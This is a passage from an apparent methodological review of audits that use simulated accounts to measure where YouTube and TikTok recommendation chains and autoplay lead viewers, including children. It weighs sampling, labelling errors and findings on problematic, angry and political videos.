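
The share of problematic videos at each step shows whether recommendations get worse along the chain. The chance of meeting at least one within *k* steps is closer to what a parent wants to know, and it can be much higher. With ten-minute videos, a full unattended session on Wi-Fi is 24 steps. If 2% of the videos at every step are problematic and the steps are independent, the chance of meeting at least one in that session is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%.

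But steps are rarely independent. If 2% of runs consist entirely of problematic videos and the other 98% contain none, the share at each step is still 2%, and so is the chance of seeing at least one problematic video within 24 steps. A small group of viewers then gets all of the problematic videos. If an audit publishes only the share, readers can't tell whether the problematic videos are concentrated in a few runs or occur independently at each step.

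Platforms' own figures have a similar problem. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report for the British regulator Ofcom, describes the "violative view rate", the estimated percentage of all views that go to videos that break a platform's rules. Because this rate covers the whole platform, it doesn't show how those views are spread among people. It also leaves out videos that are within the rules but unsuitable for a particular viewer.

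To show that autoplay is responsible, researchers need control runs in addition to these two measures. The control runs use the same training and seed videos, but the account chooses from the up-next list. The difference between the autoplay and control runs is the amplification due to autoplay. Researchers also need many runs, because even if 300 independent runs contain no problematic video, the true chance that a run contains one could still be about 1%.

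### Rules for what to watch

Most audits need a rule for what the account does next, and each rule suits a different question.

| Rule | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Passive autoplay | What does the platform play to someone who never intervenes? |
| Random choice | What do the recommendations lead to if the viewer's taste plays no part? |
| Choice by assigned interest | How does the feed respond to someone who keeps choosing one topic? |
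| Reinforcement learning | Which actions steer the feed to a given kind of video, and how quickly? |
| Language model | How does the feed respond to an interest or opinion that keywords can't identify? |

Only the passive rule tests autoplay directly. The other rules are more relevant to people who are paying attention, although choosing videos at random can serve as a comparison for autoplay.

The simplest way to give an account an interest is with a list of keywords. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, had accounts watch a video for longer if its hashtags included words such as "cat", "cooking" or "minecraft". This method takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but a video with a flat-Earth hashtag may promote the idea or mock it.

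#### Steering a feed with AutoLike

A keyword rule is fixed in advance. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed a program that would learn by trial and error how to steer a TikTok feed towards a target, such as sad videos about mental health. A classifier (software that sorts items into categories) scores each video from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the topic and from 0 to 1 for how negative it is. The two scores place the video in a square, with the target at the corner (1, 1). The program can skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost a video. It then gets a reward that depends on the next one:

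*R* = 1 − *d* / √2

Here *d* is the distance from the next video to the target, and √2 is the greatest distance possible in the square. A video at (0.6, 0.3) is about 0.81 from the target, so the reward is 0.43. The program also keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and corrects it after each step:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (*R* + *γ* × best next *Q* − old *Q*)

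The number *α* sets how fast the program learns, and *γ* sets how much weight it gives to later rewards.

This kind of learning would take thousands of videos for each target. At 30 seconds per video, 1,000 videos take more than eight hours, and TikTok's bot detection sometimes stopped the accounts before they got that far. Le and colleagues therefore used a fixed rule in their live tests. The account liked a video if the classifier's score was above 0.5, or 0.6 when the test combined topic and mood, and skipped everything else. Once the account had seen at least 100 videos and liked four of the last ten, it skipped through 50 more to test whether the effect lasted.

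An account steered towards pets got about three times as many pet videos as a control account that only scrolled. An account steered towards sad mental-health videos got two to three times as many of those as the control. Steering towards sad videos on any topic made no visible difference. These results show that likes can steer TikTok's recommendations, but they don't test whether the learning method works there. Each target had only one run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The same classifier selected which videos to like and counted the successes. It got the topic right for 81% of 126 manually checked videos, and tended to label eating-disorder videos as mental-health videos.

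#### Letting a language model decide

Newer TikTok audits use a language model as an interaction predictor, which determines how the simulated viewer responds to each video. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna et al., 2026) used one to run 68 accounts. The predictor transcribed each video's audio and gave GPT-4.1 the transcript, title and description, along with the account's assigned topic and opinion, for example that vaccines are dangerous. If the video matched, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after one or two seconds, about as long as a person might take to decide.

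The accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos, far too many for people to label. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 identified the four polarising topics with 95 to 98% accuracy. For videos on those topics, it identified the opinion expressed with 90 to 100% accuracy. Adding the transcripts had raised its accuracy by about 2 percentage points for topic and 6 for opinion.

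The simulated viewers were still crude. They didn't use the pictures to decide whether a video matched their interests, and they liked and bookmarked every match, which few people do. These accounts can show how TikTok treats a very clear signal of interest, but a real viewer with the same opinions would probably send a weaker one.

### Seeds, histories and cost

Small choices in the set-up can change what an audit finds. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, ran YouTube audits side by side, differing in only one choice. They trained accounts on either 32 fringe videos, such as ones claiming that the Earth is flat, or 32 popular videos on the same topics. The accounts then started from either a fringe or a popular seed video. In a 2023 preprint, *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's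 Recommendation Systems*, they described the fringe seed as a political video about illegal immigration and the popular one as a video about "Slapgate", Will Smith's slap at the 2022 Oscars.

Identical audits also gave somewhat different results, so Chandio and colleagues measured this variation and looked for effects beyond it. Changing the seed video shifted the average number of views of the recommended videos by 1.5 million or 2.9 million, depending on the training videos. Changing all 32 training videos shifted it by 0.8 million or 1.8 million, depending on the seed. They conclude that YouTube gives most weight to the latest video. The figures overlap, so earlier videos still matter, but a single video can have as much influence as the 32 before it.

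The length of the chain can also affect an audit's results. Videos recommended after the seed video averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth level averaged 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. An audit that stops after four steps could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that continues to ten, even with the same recommender on the same day.

Chandio and colleagues also looked for ways to save money. Each registered account cost $8 a month, but browsers that kept only YouTube's cookies, without an account, got similar recommendations. Playing a tenth of each training video seemed to work as well as playing all of it. But each comparison had only four crawls per side, so they could easily have missed a real difference. When they compared playing half of each video with playing a quarter, the uncertainty range extended to a difference of 3.5 million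 views.

Playing only part of each video is an especially doubtful shortcut for tests of autoplay. The program had turned autoplay off. It also skipped ads and paused videos, which YouTube may have registered as signs of an active viewer. YouTube might treat ten seconds of a video differently when nobody has touched the player.

These choices may explain some of the disagreements between audits. Chandio and colleagues point to two audits that reached opposite conclusions about whether YouTube leans left or right. The researchers used different seed videos, played different fractions of each video and maintained their accounts in different ways.

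### When collecting a feed changes it

A program can read YouTube's up-next list without playing the videos on it, but to find out what would follow one of them, it has to play that video. The video then becomes part of the account's history, so the program can't try the second suggestion as though the first had never played. With 40 recommendations after each video, a map ten steps deep would contain 40¹⁰ paths, or about ten quadrillion, and each path would need its own account. Chandio and colleagues followed five paths, each with an identically trained account. One account always took the top recommendation, one took the bottom one, and three chose at random, with videos near the top more likely to be picked.

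Checking whether training has worked is harder on a short-video feed because each video plays as soon as it loads. When researchers scroll through the feed to check, they train the account further, even if they skip quickly, since a skip is also a signal.

Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, trained 20 accounts to appear left-leaning or right-leaning and needed to check whether TikTok had classified them correctly. Their program logged in to each account, requested a feed from TikTok's servers, recorded the IDs of the first ten videos, and ended the session before any video could play. It did this ten times per account, but some requests failed, so it collected about 60 videos for each account instead of 100. The researchers then watched the videos in a separate browser.

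An account passed the check if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of them matched its assigned side than the other side. Seventeen accounts passed, four of them after extra training. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning.

This method gives a snapshot of the videos TikTok is about to show. It can't follow a chain of recommendations, because the next batch of videos depends partly on how the viewer reacts to the current batch. TikTok may also keep a record of the videos it has sent, even if they never play. To test autoplay, researchers want each video to count as watched, as it would for a real viewer. The snapshot is more useful for checking the account before the run begins.

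### Labelling errors

Even an accurate classifier can make a rare problem look much more common than it is. Suppose 2% of the videos in a feed are problematic, and the classifier correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 videos, it flags 18 of the 20 problematic ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The audit's estimate is then 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true share.

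A control group removes much of this error. If the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, the false alarms largely cancel out, and the measured difference is 85% of the true one (0.90 − 0.05). The comparison is then much more reliable than either percentage alone. This no longer holds if one group gets videos that are harder to classify, as happened with the Pakistani politics in Solarova and colleagues' audit.

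Labelling by hand also leaves gaps. Figeac and colleagues classified the 1,000 main sources in their data and marked the rest as unknown. This works well for counting broadcasters and politicians. An audit for violent cartoon parodies would need labels for individual videos, since the parodies may come from small channels outside the top 1,000.

### Blocked accounts

Platforms try to remove automated accounts, and researchers can't always tell when this has happened. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of their audit and 15 more after it. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to drop the country from the audit. They suspect the cause was faulty proxy servers, some of which weren't in the country the provider had promised. Pecher and colleagues didn't lose any of their 68 accounts.

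Most of the 15 accounts that were later banned had only watched videos, without liking anything or following anyone. If platforms are more likely to ban passive accounts, audits of passive viewing will lose more of their data than other audits.

A platform can also keep an account open but ignore some of its activity. Mosnar and colleagues used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of their simulated accounts. The watch histories were almost entirely accurate, but the records for most accounts were missing their likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. Solarova and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues also used the website, so TikTok may have ignored their accounts' likes too and responded mainly to what the accounts watched.

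Platforms have legitimate reasons to block bots, which can spread propaganda and inflate view counts. Even research accounts add views and likes to real people's videos. Yan and Wu avoided likes and follows partly for this reason, and Mosnar and colleagues undid what they could afterwards. Creating bots can breach a platform's terms of service, but Mosnar and colleagues argue that the Digital Services Act permits it for research into systemic risks.

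### Repeating an audit

Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat two earlier audits of how TikTok personalises its feed. The work took them about nine person-months. The published code for one audit was incomplete, and the link to the code for the other no longer worked. TikTok had also changed its website and added many more ads and livestreams. The original instructions for one audit had accounts look for videos about a sports event that was long over.

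The results had also changed. Following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed in the earlier audits, but by early 2025 watching a video did. The earlier audits had also found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found a strong effect when an account played a video four times.

TikTok may have changed its recommender in the three and a half years since the older audit, but there are other explanations. If TikTok no longer registered follows made on its website, following would seem to have less effect even if it still worked in the app. Mosnar and colleagues also corrected what they saw as a flaw in the earlier work, in which accounts had sometimes watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. Yan and Wu found in a pilot test that passively watching partisan videos wasn't enough to make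 TikTok treat an account as partisan, and that they had to search for partisan channels first. How much watching affects recommendations may therefore depend on the topic and on what else the account does.

The choice of measure can change the result even when the data are the same. Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds in different countries by their hashtags, and the effect of location looked very large by one measure but moderate by another. When they calculated the fraction of hashtags that two videos shared, most feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. When they counted any shared hashtag as a match, the similarity was about 65% between countries and 80 to 90% within the United States.

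Chance differences between accounts are also large. Two accounts that did the same things at the same time had feeds that were only 10% alike, compared with 35% in the older audit. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests soon afterwards with new accounts, they reached the same conclusions, so the results weren't simply random. They recommend repeating audits regularly with the same published code. Saving the recommended videos as well would let later researchers recalculate the old results and tell a change in the recommender from a change in what people upload.

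## Where autoplay and recommendation chains led simulated accounts

### Sessions in which autoplay chose the videos

The French audit by Figeac and colleagues offers the most direct recent evidence about autoplay, because its program let YouTube choose each next video. The audit ran from 17 January to 10 April 2022, the day of the first round of the presidential election. A session of five videos lasted about 25 minutes.

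The researchers weren't looking for harmful videos. They sorted the recommendations by type of source and, where a politician had made the video, by political affiliation. Their category for YouTube creators includes politicians with their own channels. The approximate counts for the first and last steps were:

| Source of recommended video | Step 1 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 96,000 | 74,000 |
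| Radio | 63,000 | 50,000 |
| Online news sites | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| YouTube creators | 51,000 | 65,000 |

Creators' share of these recommendations rose from about 20% to 30% in four steps, although the browsers started with no history and nobody clicked on anything. The total for all five categories fell from 261,000 to 215,000, so some of the recommendations that news organisations lost probably went to small sources the researchers hadn't labelled.

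Figeac and colleagues explain the shift partly by YouTube's tendency to recommend more of what has just played. In their statistical model, watching a creator's video multiplied the odds that a recommendation came from another creator by about 4.6. But the equivalent multiplier for radio was about 32, and radio still lost ground, so this tendency can't fully explain the shift.

The political results look more dramatic. Figeac and colleagues report 444,116 recommendations for videos by far-left figures and 150,927 for the far right, but only 1,415 for the moderate left, the centre and the moderate right combined. These totals can't be correct, because the researchers counted only about 303,000 recommendations for YouTube creators of every kind. The samples in their statistical model are smaller but show the imbalance just as clearly, with about 88,000 far-left recommendations, 15,000 far-right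 ones and 1,000 for the three moderate groups.

Autoplay doesn't seem to have caused the dominance of the far left and far right, since they already dominated at the first step and gained only slightly afterwards. YouTube's recommender may not have caused it either. The researchers' list of the 1,000 most recommended sources included only five channels from the moderate left and two from the centre. Parties that upload little will get few recommendations from any system, and Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the recommender's influence from the supply of videos. It is also reasonable to recommend a candidate's speech on a news page during an election campaign, whatever the candidate's party.

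The audit has two gaps as a test of autoplay. Its counts cover the lists beside the videos rather than the videos that autoplay played, so a video in fifteenth place counts as much as the one about to start. It also had no control group of accounts that chose from the lists, so it cannot show whether a person who clicked would have drifted less or more.

The audit in Kyrgyzstan, *Empire Amplifier*, concerned the language of videos. Parents in Bishkek, the capital, feared that YouTube was leading their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. During earlier fieldwork, researchers saw children watch 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian. A harmless Russian cartoon can still be contextually inappropriate for a family that has chosen cartoons in Kyrgyz.

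To imitate such a family, a simulated account watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos for about five minutes each. It then took eight steps, either picking a recommendation or returning to the homepage each time. The program saved the top six recommendations at each step, and students in Bishkek labelled their languages by hand. Other accounts did the same after watching Russian children's videos, or videos for adults in either language. Each of the four groups had between 41 and 47 runs.

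At the first step, the accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos got more recommendations in Kyrgyz than in any other language. By the eighth step, the odds that a recommended video was in English were 1.75 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz, and videos without words were also more common than Kyrgyz ones. An account that had watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons ended up with fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new visitor to the homepage. The other three groups kept getting mostly the language they had started with.

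The researchers didn't identify the cause of the decline. A shortage of videos doesn't explain it, because two channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours of children's programmes in Kyrgyz. One possible explanation is that small children everywhere watch wordless cartoons, so the recommendation system associates these cartoons with children's videos in every language. The decline was no longer statistically significant when an account had first watched Kyrgyz videos for adults, as might happen on a phone that a parent shares with a child.

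The program recorded autoplay videos separately, but the researchers published no separate results for them. Their findings on drift come from accounts that moved around YouTube at random, so the findings don't show what autoplay would have played for a child who left it running.

### Partisan accounts and problematic channels

For their 2023 paper, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 simulated accounts to look like American viewers with different politics. They first needed to place each video on a political scale. They collected Twitter posts that mentioned the video and checked which well-known partisans the people posting followed. The video's score was

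slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

where *R* and *L* are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing partisans they followed. If the posters followed 30 on the left and 10 on the right, the video scored −0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and the researchers divided it into five groups from very left to very right.

Each account watched 100 videos from one group, for 30 seconds per video. It then started from one of those videos and followed YouTube's up-next recommendations for up to 20 steps, to imitate autoplay. The researchers examined whether the recommended videos matched the account's politics, whether they became more extreme along the way, and whether they came from problematic channels.

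Recommendations often matched the account's politics, but they didn't match more closely with each step along the chain. For the very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting level after one step and about 1.4 times after 20. For the very-left accounts, the share of very-left videos stayed roughly stable.

The videos hardly became more extreme. The average slant of the very-right videos that the very-right accounts watched moved from +0.77 to +0.79, and the corresponding figure on the left moved from −0.75 to −0.79. With so many accounts, these changes were statistically significant, but Haroon and colleagues consider them too small to matter much. They detected no such movement among the more moderate accounts. These results give little support to the popular idea that each video is more radical than the last.

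The share of recommendations that went to problematic channels grew from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. Haroon and colleagues identified these channels using lists of 4,150 channels compiled by earlier researchers. The decline may not be real, because the lists probably missed more of the problematic channels towards the end of the chains. At the first step, 38% of the recommended channels appeared somewhere in the earlier researchers' full lists, which also include unproblematic channels, but by the twentieth step only 22% did.

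Every video from a listed channel counts as problematic, even a harmless one. The lists include QAnon, white-nationalist and conspiracy channels, but also channels labelled "socialist", "religious conservative" or "IDW" (Intellectual Dark Web, a loose group of commentators and academics critical of progressive politics). Many of their videos are ordinary political argument.

Although the share was low, 36% of the accounts got at least one recommendation from a problematic channel. The figure was 40% for very-right accounts and 32% for left and centre ones. The accounts got about 90,000 such recommendations in all, which is an average of 2.5 for each account that got any. Most viewers who followed these chains would thus see none, and a large minority would see a few. (The 90,000 are only 1.1% of the recommendations collected, which is lower than the share at the first step, so the two figures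 probably have different denominators.)

The very-right accounts may have fared worst because most of the listed channels lean right, as Haroon and colleagues note. But accounts with less extreme tastes were also led to these channels. The researchers trained more than 30 accounts only on videos from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, and the same number only on videos from its right-leaning rival, Fox News. Both groups got a growing proportion of their recommendations from problematic channels, as did a group trained on a balanced mix of very-left, centre and very-right videos.

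These chains resemble what autoplay would play to someone who never intervened, but there were no comparison accounts that had the same training and then chose their own videos. Haroon and colleagues also note that they measured what would happen if people followed the recommendations and had no data on how often people do.

### Accounts that looked for anger

*YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025) tested nearly the opposite kind of viewer. Its simulated accounts read the transcripts of the 20 or so videos on each up-next list and always chose the one that best fitted an assigned preference. An account that preferred anger, for example, chose the video with the most angry language. Control accounts started from the same videos but chose at random. Each account made 100 choices.

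Some accounts had a deliberately meaningless preference and chose the videos whose transcripts had the highest proportion of the letter "h". The table shows how much more of the preferred feature appeared in recommendations to accounts with a preference than in those to control accounts, for each type of starting video.

| Preference | News | Fitness | Gaming | Random video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
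| Anger | 138% | 271% | 116% | 90% |
| Grievance | 60% | 163% | 148% | 61% |
| Group identity ("we" and "they") | 84% | 74% | 65% | 55% |
| Negative wording | 77% | 46% | 55% | 24% |
| Positive wording | 49% | 41% | 4% | 46% |
| Letter "h" | 32% | 27% | 25% | 20% |

The bottom row roughly shows how much of the effect is unrelated to emotion. If an account keeps picking videos with a textual quirk, here the letter "h", it gets similar videos and the quirk becomes somewhat more common, although only the 20% figure in that row is statistically significant. Anger rose far more than the letter "h" from every starting point. Positive wording rose only slightly more than it in news and fitness, and less than it in gaming.

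The gap between the anger accounts and the control accounts was large after the first choice, at 0.925 on the researchers' standardised scale, and then widened slowly, by 0.005 per step, or about 0.5 over 100 steps. Despite the paper's title, positive wording grew fastest, at 0.006 per step, while negative wording showed no statistically significant growth. The audit therefore supports the idea that YouTube shows angry viewers more anger, but not that negative emotions in general grow faster than positive ones.

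To see how much the account's history contributed, Habib and Nithyanand requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in. They expected these lists to contain less anger than the personalised ones, but the personalised lists contained 6 to 9% less. Most of the effect came from the video that was playing, and the account's history slightly weakened it. History still had some influence of its own. For a fixed set of news videos that the accounts hadn't chosen, the anger accounts got recommendations with 14% more anger than the control accounts did. The differences for gaming and random videos weren't significant.

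Counting angry words is a crude way to find unsuitable videos, because it might flag a boxing lesson and miss a calm lecture promoting a conspiracy theory. The audit also provides little evidence about autoplay, since its accounts either searched the whole list of suggestions for the best match or chose at random, rather than taking the top one.

### Chains that led away from politics

On short-video feeds, some chains went in the other direction. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) started from 2,124 Shorts found by searching for the territorial disputes in the South China Sea, 281 about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, and 2,137 on general subjects. For each one, a program opened a new browser with no history and scrolled through the next 50 videos. It did this three times, once watching each video for 3 seconds, once for 15 seconds,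 and once in full, up to a minute. The audit covered 685,842 videos, including the starting ones.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated how relevant each video was to the original subject. Relevance fell almost to zero with the first recommendation, no matter how long the program had watched. Most of the videos that followed were entertainment. Joyful language became more common and angry language less common. The recommended videos also had far more views than the starting ones. Even in the general group, the share of political videos fell from about a tenth to almost nothing.

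Cakmak and colleagues interpret this as a bias against political content. But in each session YouTube had data on only one earlier video, and with so little information a recommender may just recommend what is popular. Someone who watches political Shorts every day might get a very different feed. The emotional trend is also less certain than the change of topic, because GPT-4o matched human labels for emotion only 67% of the time on two standard test sets, compared with 85% for topic.

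Under Stöcker and Preuss's distance threshold, a jump from a naval standoff to a comedy clip would count as inappropriate, though it would hurt few viewers. A feed that drifts towards entertainment may still be unsuitable for some viewers, since a cruel cartoon parody with cheerful music could easily count as joyful entertainment.

Pecher and colleagues followed TikTok accounts for much longer and found that the drift depended on the topic. In September 2025, 32 accounts each searched for and watched 25 videos about one of four topics: the flat-Earth theory, vaccines, climate change or American politics. Each topic had eight accounts, four for each side of the argument. The accounts then scrolled through the For You feed for about an hour a day for 15 days, watching and liking any video that matched their topic and opinion. They did the same with any cooking video, as cooking served as a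 neutral interest.

The eight climate accounts came across only six climate videos in the whole period. The vaccine accounts came across 126 videos on their subject and the flat-Earth accounts 735, but cooking videos overtook both over time. The politics accounts got 5,117 political videos. Politics made up about 60 to 80% of their feeds after the first days, and its share stayed high to the end. In a separate group of 32 accounts that had watched 25 cooking videos before the 25 on their subject, cooking almost completely replaced the other subjects, even politics.

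TikTok may be limiting videos on subjects that attract misinformation. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and for American politics have been used a similar number of times. But the study's design may also have contributed. Once a feed contained few vaccine videos, the account had few chances to like one, while it could keep liking cooking videos every day. This feedback loop could turn a small early difference into a large one, even if TikTok had no special rule about vaccines.

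A user who showed an interest in a false belief could stop seeing videos about it within days or keep getting them, depending on the belief. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos got an average of only two videos about vaccines in 15 days. Accounts that had watched debunkings of the flat-Earth theory got about eight videos on that subject, while those that had watched videos promoting it got many more, mostly in favour of the theory.

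In politics, the feeds mostly stayed on the side where they started, without drifting further. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four more accounts that watched and liked videos from both sides. These accounts' political recommendations leaned strongly left from the start and slightly more so after nine days. The researchers suspect that current events influenced this and note that earlier audits found TikTok leaning right.

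These two audits can't isolate the effect of autoplay, because short-video feeds always play automatically. The TikTok accounts were also far from passive.

### Audits up to 2021

The newer audits followed a decade of similar work, almost all of it on YouTube. Yesilada and Lewandowsky searched, mostly in late 2020, for studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to problematic content, and kept 23 of the 1,187 papers they screened. Seven concerned extremism and four concerned videos unsafe for children. The rest covered subjects such as conspiracy theories, false medical claims and racism. They counted 14 studies that implicated the recommender, seven with mixed results and two that didn't implicate it.

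This count is less conclusive than it looks. The studies were too different for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. The reviewers also treated all the studies as equally good, and they counted a recommendation as leading to problematic content even if the viewer was already watching such content. For example, in one of the 14 studies, by Hussein and colleagues, simulated accounts that watched conspiracy videos got more of them. In another, by Alfano and colleagues, a program that started from videos about martial arts and tiny houses reached conspiracy theories. The second result is much more worrying for an ordinary viewer, but each counts as one study against the recommender.

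Only four of the 23 studies gave their accounts a viewing history. The others observed what YouTube recommends when it has no history to use. The missing history may matter less than it seems if the current video influences recommendations most, as Habib and Nithyanand's signed-out lists suggest, but those studies would miss any effect that builds up over months.

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, and more from sources it considered authoritative. In *What's "Up Next"?*, Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021) studied its recommendations after this change, from 7 March to 22 April 2020, during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Every day they took the 20 newest videos for each of the searches "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty". They saved the top five recommendations for each video, then the top five for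 each of those, for three steps in total. This gave up to 3,100 recommendations per search per day.

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues found signs that YouTube was promoting established news outlets, as it had said it would, but misleading and controversial videos still appeared among the recommendations. The pattern varied with the subject. The researchers used no accounts or cookies, and their branching chains include many videos that autoplay would never reach, because autoplay plays only the first recommendation on each list. They considered the top recommendations after the first video the most important, since viewers are most likely to see those, whether through autoplay or by choice.

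### Presence, growth and the effect of autoplay

Good evidence supports the claim that recommendation chains contain problematic videos. Haroon and colleagues provide the clearest numbers, and most of the studies in the 2022 review also support the claim, as does the persistence of flat-Earth videos on TikTok. How common such videos are depends on the definition. In the largest audit, they made up at most 2.5% of recommendations under a broad definition. The French, Kyrgyz and Shorts audits measured other things, so they aren't evidence for or against the claim.

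Evidence is mixed on whether the share of problematic videos grows further along a chain. Haroon and colleagues found that the share from problematic channels doubled over ten steps, while the slant of the videos barely changed. Habib and Nithyanand's accounts that sought out angry content were shown steadily more of it. In France, the share from YouTube creators grew with each step, whereas the far left and far right were prominent from the start. Political content disappeared on Shorts, and two of the three subjects prone to misinformation nearly disappeared on TikTok. A chain can evidently lead towards problematic videos or away from them, depending on the platform, the subject and what the account does.

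None of these audits tested whether autoplay causes more exposure than choosing videos does. Figeac and colleagues used autoplay and Haroon and colleagues imitated it, but neither team included a comparison group that chose videos. The other researchers had their accounts choose or scroll, or only collected lists. The argument that autoplay is especially harmful therefore still depends on Stöcker and Preuss's model and on the reasoning that a passive viewer can't reject a bad suggestion.

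Control runs could settle this for a given platform, but the answer would depend on how the control accounts chose videos. Accounts that avoided disturbing videos would probably do better than autoplay, while those that chose like Habib and Nithyanand's might do considerably worse, because they would skip a harmless first suggestion for an angrier one further down.

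## What accounts registered as children were shown

Few of the audits described so far used accounts registered to children. Campaign groups and a few academics have used such accounts to test whether platforms keep unsuitable videos away from young viewers. But the best-known figure about small children comes from an older audit that did not use a child's account.

### Random walks through toddlers' videos

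In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) studied the kind of cartoon parodies that had alarmed parents in 2017. They calculated that a toddler who follows YouTube's recommendations has a 3.5% chance of encountering an inappropriate video within ten steps. Researchers still quote this figure in 2026, but it describes YouTube as it was in 2019.

The researchers first needed a program that could recognise inappropriate videos. Two of the researchers and one student from a group of 76 labelled each of about 4,800 videos. They called a video disturbing if it was aimed at children aged one to five but contained, for example, sexual hints, child abuse or frightening scenes. Any video for toddlers that would get a PG rating in a cinema also counted as disturbing. They called a video restricted if it wasn't aimed at toddlers and was unsuitable for anyone under 17.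 They classed both disturbing and restricted videos as inappropriate.

The resulting classifier sorted videos into appropriate and inappropriate with 84.3% accuracy, but a program that approved everything would have scored 71.9%, because that share of the labelled videos was appropriate. The classifier used each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics such as likes, but not its footage or sound. The thumbnail helped most, which is a weakness because uploaders usually give disturbing videos innocent thumbnails.

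In each walk, a program searched YouTube, picked one of the top ten results at random, and then followed randomly chosen recommendations for ten steps. It made 100 walks for each search term. Searches for ordinary children's cartoons led to at least one inappropriate video in 1.3% of walks. The 3.5% figure came from another list of search terms, which Papadamou and colleagues made by taking phrases from the titles of suspected parodies and deleting the indecent words.

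They conclude that young children are "likely" to encounter disturbing videos. That word doesn't fit a 3.5% chance per session, but it makes more sense for a child who watches often. If the sessions were independent, a child who watched one a day would have about an even chance of encountering an inappropriate video within three weeks. At 1.3% per session, reaching an even chance would take nearly eight weeks.

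Most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the first step. In searches related to *Peppa Pig*, 2.3% of walks included an inappropriate video by that step, and only 2.9% did by the tenth. The recommendations in these walks therefore showed no sign of getting steadily worse along the chain.

A random walk models a child who is equally likely to pick any recommendation and never goes back to a favourite video. A real toddler probably prefers familiar characters and might choose a parody more often than a random picker would. A toddler who touches nothing gets the top recommendation every time, but the program picked that one only occasionally. Papadamou and colleagues also couldn't test YouTube Kids, because YouTube offered no way to collect its videos automatically.

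The classifier's errors are a bigger problem. Papadamou and colleagues checked all 338 videos it had flagged during the walks and found that about 286 were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed, and five of those (1.6%) were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,900 disturbing videos, ten times as many as it caught. A sample of 300 is small, but even if the true rate were only 0.5%, it would have missed almost 900. The real chance of meeting a disturbing video in 2019 was therefore probably well above 3.5%, at least under their broad definition.

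The paper includes no response from YouTube, but the researchers checked whether the videos they had labelled were still online. By May 2019, YouTube or the uploaders had taken down 20.5% of the disturbing ones. The disturbing videos had been uploaded two and a half years earlier on average.

### Two pairs of young gamers

A later test did use children's accounts and had a comparison group. The Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Leads Young Gamers to Videos of Guns, School Shootings* (2023) describes four YouTube accounts, two registered to nine-year-old boys and two to 14-year-old boys. The project, an American watchdog that investigates technology companies, played at least 100 gameplay videos on each account to establish a history of watching video games. The videos played on the younger boys' accounts included Roblox and Lego Star Wars, while those on the older boys' accounts were mostly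 of shooting games.

For 30 days in November 2022, researchers recorded every video that YouTube recommended on the accounts' home pages. One account of each age watched some of the recommended videos, and the other ignored them all. YouTube recommended videos of real firearms 382 times to the nine-year-old account that watched videos and 34 times to the one that didn't. The 14-year-old account that watched got 1,325 of these recommendations, and the other got 172. These totals include repeats, such as a video of a rifle being fired at a replica of a human head, which YouTube recommended 22 times to the 14-year-old account that watched.

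Each condition had one account, so some of the difference could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an eleven-fold gap in one pair and a nearly eight-fold gap in the other. YouTube evidently responded to what the accounts watched. How troubling this is depends on which recommendations the researchers opened. If they picked gun videos whenever they could, any recommender that follows a viewer's interests would produce a large increase. The raw counts could also overstate the difference if the active accounts loaded their home pages more often and so got more recommendations of every kind.

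The accounts that ignored their recommendations don't have this problem. After watching only gaming videos, the nine-year-old's account still got about one video of real firearms a day, and the 14-year-old's got almost six. A recommender could easily suggest gun videos to the older boy's account if many people who watch shooting games also watch videos about guns.

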